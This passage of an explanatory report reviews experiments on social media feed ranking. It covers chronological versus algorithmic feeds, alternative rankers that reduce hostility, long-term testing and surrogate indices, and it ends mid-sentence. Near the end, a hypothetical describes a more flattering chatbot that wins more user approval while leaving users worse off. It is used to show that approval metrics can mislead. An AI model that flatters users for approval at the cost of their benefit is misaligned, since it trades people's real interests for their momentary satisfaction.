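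Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's demographics, and the results held. They also used people's characteristics to predict who would start on the chronological feed, and found that the effects did not vary significantly with the prediction. But they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they did not measure. For example, people who want more control over what they see might both avoid the algorithm and react to it more strongly.

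The raw averages for all four groups are suggestive. The last column is the average share of the Republican policy priorities that people shared.

| Feed before and during the study | Investigating Trump unacceptable | Negative view of Zelensky | Republican priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 37.8% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% | 42.5% |
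| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 44.3% |

Three of the groups look much alike, but the group that used the chronological feed both before and during the study differs from them. We would expect this if the algorithm changes people within weeks and the change then persists. The effect would also level off rather than keep adding up over ten years, since people who had just spent seven weeks with the algorithm resembled those who had been using it all along. But the resemblance may be a coincidence, because the people who started on the algorithmic feed already differed from the others.

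A direct test of persistence would switch chronological users to the algorithm and then switch some of them back. Nobody in this experiment went through both changes. Nature Asia nevertheless wrote that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", and T-invariant described the shift as irreversible. But in the interview itself, Zhuravskaya said that the team could not claim to know how long the effect lasts.

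### How an effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to people following accounts that the algorithm showed them. Those accounts remain in the chronological feed if people later return to it.

The team could see which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The two groups did not differ significantly in following liberal accounts. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed, so there is no sign that long-term users dropped the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

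Better evidence comes from a browser extension that 599 people ran at the end of the study. It saved the first 100 posts of both feeds, including the one the person was not using, so the researchers could see what people who had switched to the algorithm would have seen if they had switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, but the team found no such difference before the experiment. This establishes fairly well that using the algorithm changed people's chronological feeds, but not whether that change keeps their opinions in place.

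New follows probably do not account for all of the change in opinion. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, whereas the share with a negative view of Zelensky rose by 7.4 points. Some people who already followed such accounts may have added more, which this measure would miss. Others may have changed their minds and had no reason to change them back. Philine Widmer, another co-author, called the account-following explanation a "proposed mechanism" in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026). She also said the team had not expected such a one-sided result, so the explanation needs to be tested on new data.

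Gauthier and colleagues think the same mechanism could explain why deactivating Facebook reduced issue polarization in 2018. People who leave a platform no longer see the accounts they follow, while people who only turn off its ranking still do. Gauthier and colleagues add that deactivation in 2020 seemed to reduce support for Trump, though that result did not meet the stricter significance threshold its researchers had set. The comparison is rough because deactivation changes far more than which accounts people see.

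How long an effect lasts may depend on where the platform stores the record of a user's past behaviour. A followed account stays in the feed until the user unfollows it, but a recommendation system that learns from recent behaviour can adjust by itself. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, 2024) tested this with automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of real users. When the accounts copying partisan viewers switched to moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar stopped favouring partisan videos within about 30 videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly. Because bots have no opinions, the experiment could not show whether a person's opinions would have recovered as quickly as the sidebar did.

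### When the control group's feed changes

Haugen also objected that Meta had some of its most aggressive election protections in place during the 2020 experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later tried to measure the effect of such protections in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranked feed, some meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. The chronological experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the control group's feed changed partway through, which Guess and colleagues did not report.

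Bagchi and colleagues used a Meta dataset that records how often Facebook users viewed links to news sites. They compared more than a thousand trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets over the year around the experiment. From election day, 3 November, until early March, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than before.

This matters most for one of the experiment's best-known findings, that the chronological feed contained 69% more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed. If the emergency measures reduced such content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed, the difference without them would have been about 28%. If they had the same effect but only from election day, which left 50 of the experiment's 90 days, the difference would have been about 46%. On either assumption, ranking still reduced untrustworthy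 content, but by much less than the experiment reported.

These numbers are rough. Bagchi and colleagues classified news outlets by their ratings for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from any source with two or more reports for misinformation. The exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are not public. False stories may also have surged after the election, in which case the 24% is an underestimate of the measures' effect. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the changes may explain a considerable portion of the difference. The abstract of *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* is less cautious and claims to demonstrate that the measures reduced misinformation in the control group.

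Guess and colleagues replied that the emergency measures limit how far their results generalize but do not undermine the experiment's internal validity, meaning that it still correctly estimates the effect of the change they made. They are right, because users were assigned to feeds at random, so the difference between the groups is still the effect of having a chronological feed instead of the one Meta was running that autumn. But that feed should not be treated as Facebook's normal one. Guess and colleagues had warned in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not know that the system had changed during the study.

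The criticism matters less for the null results on attitudes. Untrustworthy sources supplied about 2.6% of what the control group saw. If the emergency measures had cut that share by 24%, it would normally have been about 3.4%, a difference of less than one post in a hundred. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut exposure to such sources by much more and found no measurable effect on attitudes.

But the measures may also have made the ranked feed less polarizing. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later criticism of research done jointly with platforms, describes them as an intentional change to the algorithm to reduce polarization, and points out that none of the original publications mentioned them. If they had that effect, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of ranking, and would have understated the harm that ordinary ranking does. The experiment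 with like-minded sources ran on the same dates, but both of its groups had ranked feeds, so the measures could have affected both.

Researchers who work without the platform still have this problem. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their seven-week study without their knowing. Meta's researchers could at least have found out what their company had changed and compared the results before and after each change.

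Platforms also keep changing after an experiment ends. Kevin Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram made its feed much more algorithmic in the summer of 2021, in response to TikTok. The 2020 experiment therefore compared a chronological feed with a version of Instagram that had disappeared two years before the results came out. X's feed has kept at least some of its earlier tendencies. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that "For you" still shows more political and right-leaning posts than "Following", and 39% more toxic ones. That audit measured only what the feed contained, so it does not show that switching the algorithm on today would change people's opinions as it did in 2023.

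## What changes when a feed is ranked for something other than reactions

Turning off a feed's algorithm is an indirect way to test whether ranking posts by predicted reactions does harm, because it changes other things too. People who switch to X's chronological feed stop seeing posts from accounts they do not follow, and on any chronological feed the accounts that post most often take up the most room. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, platforms that test chronological feeds usually leave some quality filters in them and compare them with the full ranking system, which also uses signals other than predicted reactions. If attitudes are the same in both groups, ranking by predicted reactions may be harmless, or turning off the algorithm may have removed something useful along with the harm.

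Researchers can test the effect of a feed's ranking goal more directly by keeping the feed ranked and changing the goal. For example, they might move hostile posts down or prioritize posts that both Democrats and Republicans would value. The result still depends on which new goal they choose. If adding good journalism to a feed makes people less hostile, the old ranking may have made them more hostile, or the journalism may have reduced their hostility even though the old ranking hadn't increased it.

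### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues compared three rankings without changing anyone's feed. In February 2023, users rated tweets from two of them, Twitter's engagement ranking and a chronological feed. The table shows the differences between these two in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement ranking scored higher.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
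|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | Not asked | 0.24 |
| User wants to see tweets like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users were slightly more satisfied with the engagement ranking, and its tweets made them a little happier (0.12 SD). It did worst on politics, where its tweets were much angrier and users wanted them less.

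For the third ranking, the team scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent, then kept the ten highest. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement ranking. But almost all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the other political side and fewer that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers felt no better about that side than they did with the engagement ranking. Ranking by what people say they want might therefore make their feeds more pleasant while strengthening echo chambers.

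This finding is tentative, because the team had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from and Twitter had already selected half of them for engagement. Users might welcome polite tweets from the other side if more were available. Ties must also have been common because there were so few possible scores, and the team broke them at random. When the team instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side.

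People may also prefer posts that leave them with less accurate beliefs. Jason Burton and colleagues tested this on a simulated feed, as described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. They had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, vote on 72 short posts. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on six topics, read three of the posts and stated their beliefs again. Those who saw posts that their own political side had voted for ended up with less accurate and more polarized beliefs than people with any of the four other rankings, yet users rated this kind of feed as more insightful.

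Burton's experiment is close to a pure test of ranking by approval signals, since votes alone determined which posts one group saw. In some cases, liberals and conservatives agreed more after reading posts that both sides had voted for. But participants read three posts and answered again immediately, which is very different from using a platform for years.

### Moving hostile posts in people's real feeds

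*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports a ten-day experiment on X that changed how many hostile political posts people saw in their feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe how the experiment worked in an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

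Participants installed a *browser extension*, a small program that can alter a web page before the user sees it. When they opened X's "For You" feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight kinds of content, such as hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then sent back the feed in a new order, without X's involvement. The feed took about three seconds longer to load for all participants, including those whose feeds stayed the same.

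The team ran two experiments side by side in the summer of 2024, one with 727 people and the other with 529, each with its own control group. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down treated users' feeds in the first experiment. It moved an average of 85 posts per person per day, though half of the users had 22 or fewer moved, and exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%. Treated users in the second experiment got an average of 11 extra hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds, which raised their exposure by 23%.

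The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each result is weak evidence by itself, because an experiment this size would miss a true effect of two points about half the time. Together they are more convincing, because they come from separate groups and go in opposite directions, as the team had predicted. If neither change had any effect, a combined difference this large would occur about three times in a thousand.

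The extension also put short surveys in the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people reported about 5 points less anger when they saw fewer hostile posts and 5 points more when they saw extra ones. Emotions did not differ significantly in the final survey, so the effect on mood probably faded quickly. Nobody knows whether the effect on feelings towards the other party lasted longer.

The two studies of X cover two steps by which ranking could lead to polarization. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking selected more hostile posts, and Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing more of them made people colder towards the other party. The findings are in some tension, however, because people in the second study reacted more to political posts than to other posts, but no more to hostile political posts than to moderate ones. On that evidence, ranking by reactions would promote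 political posts in general, including hostile ones.

### Five alternative rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind on Facebook, X and Reddit. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between people, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. The test ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 participants. A browser extension applied one of the five rankers to each participant's feed, except in a control group about twice the size of each of the other groups.

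The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard error. "Reported experience" combines questions about the previous two weeks on each platform, such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
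|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.025 (0.019) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and the like | −0.042 (0.017) | −0.016 (0.019) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | −0.064 (0.017) |
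| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.010 (0.018) |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 (0.017) | −0.068 (0.018) |
| **All five** | | **−0.027 (0.012)** | **−0.038 (0.012)** |

The first two rankers show how a new goal can replace predicted reactions in the scoring formula. Uprank Bridging scores each post by $B$, its average on six constructive qualities. The second ranker uses

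$$\text{score} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}M - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

where $M$ is the average for manipulative or divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, and $T$ is the average for toxic language, such as insults and threats. Suppose a thoughtful but furious post scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on $B$, $M$ and $T$, and a blander one scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging puts the furious post first, by 0.6 to 0.4, but the second ranker puts the blander post first, by 0.30 to 0.20. Neither ranker could bring in new posts. They reordered up to 50 that the platform had already picked, so predicted reactions still affected which posts were available.

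Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. People became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant on its own. The gap between their ratings of the two parties, which averaged about 40 points out of 100, shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5-point drop to reversing two and a half years of rising polarization, but it was significant only at the 10% level. At the rate of 0.021 SD a year that Allcott and colleagues used, the 0.027 SD fall is closer to one and a quarter years.

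Stray and colleagues also compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points that Piccardi's team found on X, but Piccardi's figure measures only the change in warmth towards the other party. If the 1.5 points divide between the parties in the same way as the full index, warmth towards the other party rose by about 0.7 points.

General trust in other people rose by 0.062 SD, but several other outcomes did not change significantly, including wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, and knowledge of the news. The wellbeing estimate is fairly precise, with an interval of about 0.04 SD either side of zero. The interval for news knowledge runs from about −0.11 to 0.07, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook. Even the ranker that added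 news did not detectably improve news knowledge.

#### How strong is the result?

The team registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three: polarization, reported experience and time on the platforms. If the rankers had no effect and the ten tests were independent, three or more would be significant only about 1% of the time, so the rankers probably had some effect. The evidence for an effect on polarization alone is weaker. Its p-value is about 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for ten outcomes, although polarization was the main target of four of the five rankers.

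Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, was most struck that polarization fell with every ranker. If the rankers had no true effect, five independent experiments would all show a fall one time in 32. But these five share a control group, so if its members happened to be a little more polarized, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization. With a control group twice the size of the others, all five would show a fall roughly one time in nine, even with no true effect. The consistency is encouraging, but much less so than five independent successes would be. The experiment was also too small to tell which ranker works best.

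About 16,800 people completed the first survey, 5,700 the second, just before the election, and 3,739 the last, in January 2025. The team had hoped for up to 12,000 in the last survey. Dropout was about equal in the treatment and control groups, so it probably did not cause the difference between them. But people willing to keep a researcher's extension for months may respond differently from those who removed it. Also, 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

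The "six months" in the paper's abstract refers to the whole experiment. The two bridging rankers started in early September and the other three in October, so people had used the new feeds for only about three to four months when they answered the final survey.

The effect may also depend on X. When the team left out everyone who had used X before the experiment, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. That could be because X's usual feed is more polarizing than the others, or because the remaining sample was smaller and its estimate was lower by chance.

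Stray suggests in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that Meta's 2020 experiments found no such effect because they tested different algorithms. In a commentary quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker likewise warn against generalizing between platforms or years. But the results may conflict less than they seem to. Deactivating Facebook or Instagram in 2020 reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.03 SD, almost the same as the 0.027 SD here, though the 2020 estimates had to meet a stricter threshold for significance.

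### Would people use a less hostile feed?

If hostile posts keep people on a platform, a company that ranks posts to increase use has a reason to keep showing them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to browser-extension experiments, notes that extensions can record time, clicks and likes, so researchers can estimate what a change would cost the company.

The evidence is mixed on whether people use a platform less when their feed is less hostile. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025) hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks and found that people spent less time there and saw fewer ads. The early version of the paper by Piccardi's team reported no significant change in use, but according to later accounts in The Decoder and ScienceBlog, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less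 time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw.

In the experiment with five rankers, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People spent only about 5.6, 1.8 and 3.0 minutes a day, respectively, on these sites from their computers, so the changes were between 6% and 11%. Stray says the team does not know why X was different. Stafford speculates that X's usual feed had become so infuriating that people were relieved to see the new ones.

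These pooled figures appear to describe only the two bridging rankers. They match the separate results for those two almost exactly, whereas the simple average of all five rankers on X is a rise of 0.13 minutes. The likely reason is that the analysis of daily use compares people only with others who have the same start date. Stray and colleagues gave the control group the same start dates as the bridging rankers, and the other three rankers started about a month later. Time on X fell by half a minute with Diverse Approval, so a company could not count on every feed designed to reduce hostility to increase time on X. The pooled result for polarization does not have this problem, as it is close to the average of the five.

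The worse reported experiences came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts they might have valued. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but also worsened reported experience the most. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm reduced polarization nearly as much without significantly worsening reported experience, so reducing polarization may not require giving people a worse experience.

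### Testing an engagement ranking against two alternatives

On Facebook and X, outside researchers can alter the platform's ranking but cannot see exactly what it rewards. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders supply their own feeds, so William Brady and colleagues could build their own engagement ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment, which covered the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The team randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to the engagement feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that showed fewer toxic posts and fewer posts from very frequent posters.

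Comparing three groups helps separate the harm of one ranking from the benefit of another. The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. The third feed consistently had less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

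People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, which surprised the researchers. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports related evidence from four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. The simulation isolates the ranking from everything else that happens on a real network, which the Bluesky experiment could not do.

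These effects are on what people believe about others. Northwestern University reports no significant change in what participants themselves posted, liked or shared, but with fewer than 700 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small change. Bluesky's users also lean left, so a politically mixed audience might respond differently.

### What a small average effect means for a population

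A fall of 0.027 SD is hardly noticeable in one person. It would leave the average treated user more polarized than about 49% of the control group instead of 50%. But small shifts can matter more at the extremes. If polarization follows a bell curve and everyone's falls by 0.027 SD, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would drop from 2.28% to 2.13%. That is about 140,000 fewer people in a population of 100 million.

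That calculation assumes that the most polarized people move as much as everyone else, which the experiment did not establish. An average can also combine gains in one group with losses in another. News knowledge did not change significantly overall, but it fell by 0.147 SD among participants who were not Democrats, while the estimate for Democrats was a small rise. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the result may be due to chance.

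Less hostility towards the other party also does not necessarily mean less political violence. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in support for violence and acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether the two are closely related.

Changing the feed everywhere people use social media could have a larger effect. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent about ten minutes a day on the three platforms, but about half of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day in total. Covering all of that time might reduce polarization by more than 0.2 SD if the effect grew in proportion, but there is little reason to expect that it would. Piccardi's participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X with over nine-tenths of the hostile posts moved out of sight, and their warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.08 SD, assuming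 that ratings have an SD of 25 points.

Stray and colleagues also expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because less polarized people share less polarizing posts. Their experiment could not test this because participants' friends still had the usual rankings. Even if the effect were no larger, a ranking change can reach every user at once and stay in place. One-off exercises, such as a conversation with someone from the other party, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 points out of 100, but someone has to recruit people for them, and the benefit tends to fade.

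## Why a short experiment can mislead

People in the feed experiments had used the altered feeds for about four months at most when they answered their final surveys. Companies usually run shorter experiments. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that most experiments at 13 organizations last two weeks or less. Their paper sets out what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on after a day-long workshop. Effects often change over time, so an effect at two weeks can be a poor guide to the effect at two years.

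### How an effect can change over the months

A *novelty effect* fades. People press a new button because it is new and later lose interest. An *accumulating effect* keeps growing because each week adds a little and almost none of it wears off. *User learning* is a change in how people respond after they learn how a product has changed. Someone who keeps opening disappointing videos may start to ignore recommendations, and this change levels off once they know what to expect.

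Suppose a company changes its feed and tracks an outcome where higher scores are better. The table gives an invented example of each path, in hundredths of a standard deviation. $t$ is the number of months since the change.

| Path | Formula | 2 weeks | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading novelty | $1 + 4 \times (1/4)^t$ | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accumulating harm | $-t/3$ | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −4.0 | −8.0 |
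| User learning | $-1 + 3 \times (1/2)^t$ | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A two-week test would make the fading benefit look three times as large as it turns out to be. For user learning, it would make a harmful change look helpful, because the harm doesn't start until the second month.

The accumulating harm grows by 0.01 SD every three months. Without baseline data, a simple comparison would need about 5.7 million people per group to detect it at two weeks, but only 2,500 per group at two years. The longer test also takes fewer total months of participation, about 120,000 compared with 5.7 million. For the other two paths, a larger two-week test would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) recommends running such experiments until the effect settles.

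### How Google measured what users had learned

Google earns money when people click on the ads beside its search results. Showing more ads can bring in more money at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured this learning.

Running an A/B test for longer wasn't enough to measure the effect of learning. The immediate effect of showing different ads was much larger, and it varied with the seasons and with other updates to the system, so small changes in it could hide the effect of learning.

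So the team added a *post-period*. One group of users had the usual ads (A) for months while another had the new ones (B), and then both groups got A. Any difference in how often they clicked now had to come from what they had seen before. If $Y(\text{past}, \text{present})$ is a user's tendency to click, the post-period measures

$$Y(B, A) - Y(A, A)$$

But this method gives an answer only after the treatment has ended. To track users' learning as it happened, the team also drew a new random set of users each day from a large pool that normally had A, and gave them B for that day only. Comparing long-term B users with these one-day B users gives $Y(B,B) - Y(A,B)$, which is the effect of past exposure to B, because both groups see the same ads that day.

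*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click shifted and then gradually levelled off, and a single learning rate fitted all ten cases reasonably well. Willingness rose among people who had seen better ads and fell among those who had seen worse ones. The aspects of quality that mattered were how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were. Google later halved the number of ads in its mobile search over two years, which the paper reports was good for both users and the business.

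The method has weaknesses. Google identified users by cookies, small files that people can delete, so the users it could follow for months may have been unusual. The team thought this was unlikely to explain the results, because it is hard to see why such a bias would vary with ad quality. Changes to the page layout were much harder to model than changes to the ads, and an experiment on users could not show how advertisers would respond.

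### When longer tests changed the answer

Several platforms have found that their early results were wrong in size or direction. These cases come from Sigerson and colleagues and from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which drew on an earlier workshop.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, such as those against clickbait, from its ranking | After 1 month, posts viewed rose by about 0.4% | After 2 years, activity was lower |
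| YouTube moved "trashy" or tabloid-style videos down | After 3 weeks, watch time fell by 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time was above the comparison group's |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher |
| Pinterest introduced badges | Daily users rose by 7% | The rise shrank to 2.5% |

In the first three cases, the effect changed sign. Each case changed the quality of what people received, and the lower-quality version did better at first. Similarly, when Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people searched more because they had to rephrase their queries, but they gradually came back less often. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* uses this example to warn companies against judging a search engine by its number of queries.

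Effects can also keep their sign and grow for a long time. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Pandora, an internet radio service, assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups with different amounts of advertising and kept them there for 21 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

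All these outcomes measure use, which companies record automatically for every user. There is much less long-term evidence on wellbeing or attitudes. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had a new ranking with a group that had been kept off it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the two groups were the same size, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.018 SD. A harm growing by 0.01 SD every three months would have reached 0.02 SD after six months, so the survey would probably have detected it. If the comparison group was much smaller, the survey could easily have missed that harm.

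#### Keeping some users off a change

The Facebook survey used a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group from which a company withholds a change for a long time to measure lasting effects. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks, then use holdouts to judge a team's work over 6 to 12 months. A holdout can also cover many changes at once. Collis used a holdout at Facebook for the nine-year experiment in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

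Holdouts can be hard to interpret because the rest of the product keeps changing. After a year, the difference between the groups reflects every update since the start, including updates that depended on each other. Ranking systems also change by themselves as they learn from new data. The company therefore gets a good estimate of how its whole programme affected users, but may not be able to tell which part caused the harm.

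Companies also have to act on what they find. Ravi Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept a change that hurts their current metrics for the sake of a benefit two years later. Many teams optimize for the short term because it is more convenient.

### Do users adjust within three months?

Stray and colleagues suspect that the effects they measured in their experiment with five alternative rankers had already settled, because participants had used the new feeds for three to four months and "users respond to platform changes over about three months". If they are right, the small fall in polarization they found would neither have faded as the novelty wore off nor grown with more time.

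The claim appears to go back to Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. This is a theoretical paper about recommendation systems, and its own tests use simulated users. In its main example, a system can recommend "Choc", which is immediately appealing but makes users less satisfied over time, or "Kale", which does the opposite. Each Kale adds 1 to a running total $p$ and each Choc subtracts 1, while older recommendations gradually count for less:

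$$p_{t+1} = \beta p_t \pm 1, \qquad \text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau p}}$$

Engagement is satisfaction multiplied by the immediate appeal of the item. Suppose Choc is 1.5 times as appealing as Kale. A system that makes 20 recommendations a day has always recommended Kale, then switches entirely to Choc. With $\beta = 0.999$ and $\tau = 0.001$, engagement is still 28% higher than before the switch after two weeks. It drops below its old level after about 37 days and ends up 45% lower. With $\beta = 0.9999$ and $\tau = 0.0001$, engagement starts and ends at the same levels as in the first case, but takes just over a year to drop below its old level.

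The model explains how a short test can give an effect the wrong sign, but the timescale in the model depends on a number that the researcher chooses. Mladenov and colleagues cite the Google advertising study and a YouTube experiment that made recommendations more varied as evidence that real users change slowly. They describe the changes in the Google study as happening "over a period of months". Google usually ran its studies for about three months, but users may have taken more or less time than that to adjust. The YouTube experiment ran for more than four months, and its effect grew over time.

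Specialists at the 2026 workshop provided better support. They said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the rest follows the same curve, a two-week test captures 29% of the final effect and a three-month test captures 88%. So three months is a reasonable rule of thumb for testing effects on how often people use a platform, though Facebook's experience with clickbait suggests that even this can be too short. Feelings about political parties may change faster or much more slowly, and neither the Google nor the YouTube study measured them.

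### Predicting the long term from early measures

A company that can't wait two years for a result may try to predict it from a *surrogate*, a short-term measure that stands in for a long-term outcome. The simplest surrogate is an early version of the outcome itself, such as activity in the first week when the outcome is activity after six months. Sigerson and colleagues say that more elaborate methods often struggle to beat this. But this approach can't be used for an outcome that has no early version, such as whether advice turned out well.

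Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction, using two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who got the treatment and the surrogates $S$, but not the long-term outcome $Y$. The second is ordinary data on people for whom both $S$ and $Y$ are known, but not the treatment. Both also include background characteristics $X$, such as age. The *surrogate index* is the average outcome, in the second dataset, of people with given surrogates and background:

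$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

Researchers calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. They estimate the long-term effect by subtracting the untreated group's average from the treated group's average.

The method needs two assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee:

- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. Once we know someone's surrogates and background, knowing whether they were treated should not help us predict their outcome.
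- **Comparability.** The link between the surrogates and the outcome is the same in both datasets.

Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment works entirely through the surrogates. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy also requires that no hidden trait influences both the surrogates and the outcome. Free time is an example, since people with more of it may use a platform more both this week and next year. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for cases with such hidden traits.

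The index can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California by setting aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicting them with data from three other sites. Using only the first six quarters of data, they came close to the programme's nine-year effect, with a standard error 35% smaller. But having a job in the second year is more closely related to having one in the ninth than a thumbs-up is to a good decision.

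#### When approval rises and benefit falls

Suppose a chatbot has three equally large groups of users, and how well it can help with their problems differs by group. A company plans to replace it with a more flattering version. Approval is the number of thumbs-up per 1,000 messages, and benefit is a score out of 100 for how much better off the user is six months later.

| Users | Approval, old | Benefit, old | Approval, new | Benefit, new |
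|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely helped | 2 | 50 | 4 | 47 |
| Sometimes helped | 4 | 60 | 6 | 57 |
| Often helped | 6 | 70 | 8 | 67 |
| **Average** | **4** | **60** | **6** | **57** |

With the old version, each extra thumbs-up goes with 5 more points of benefit, so the company's surrogate index is

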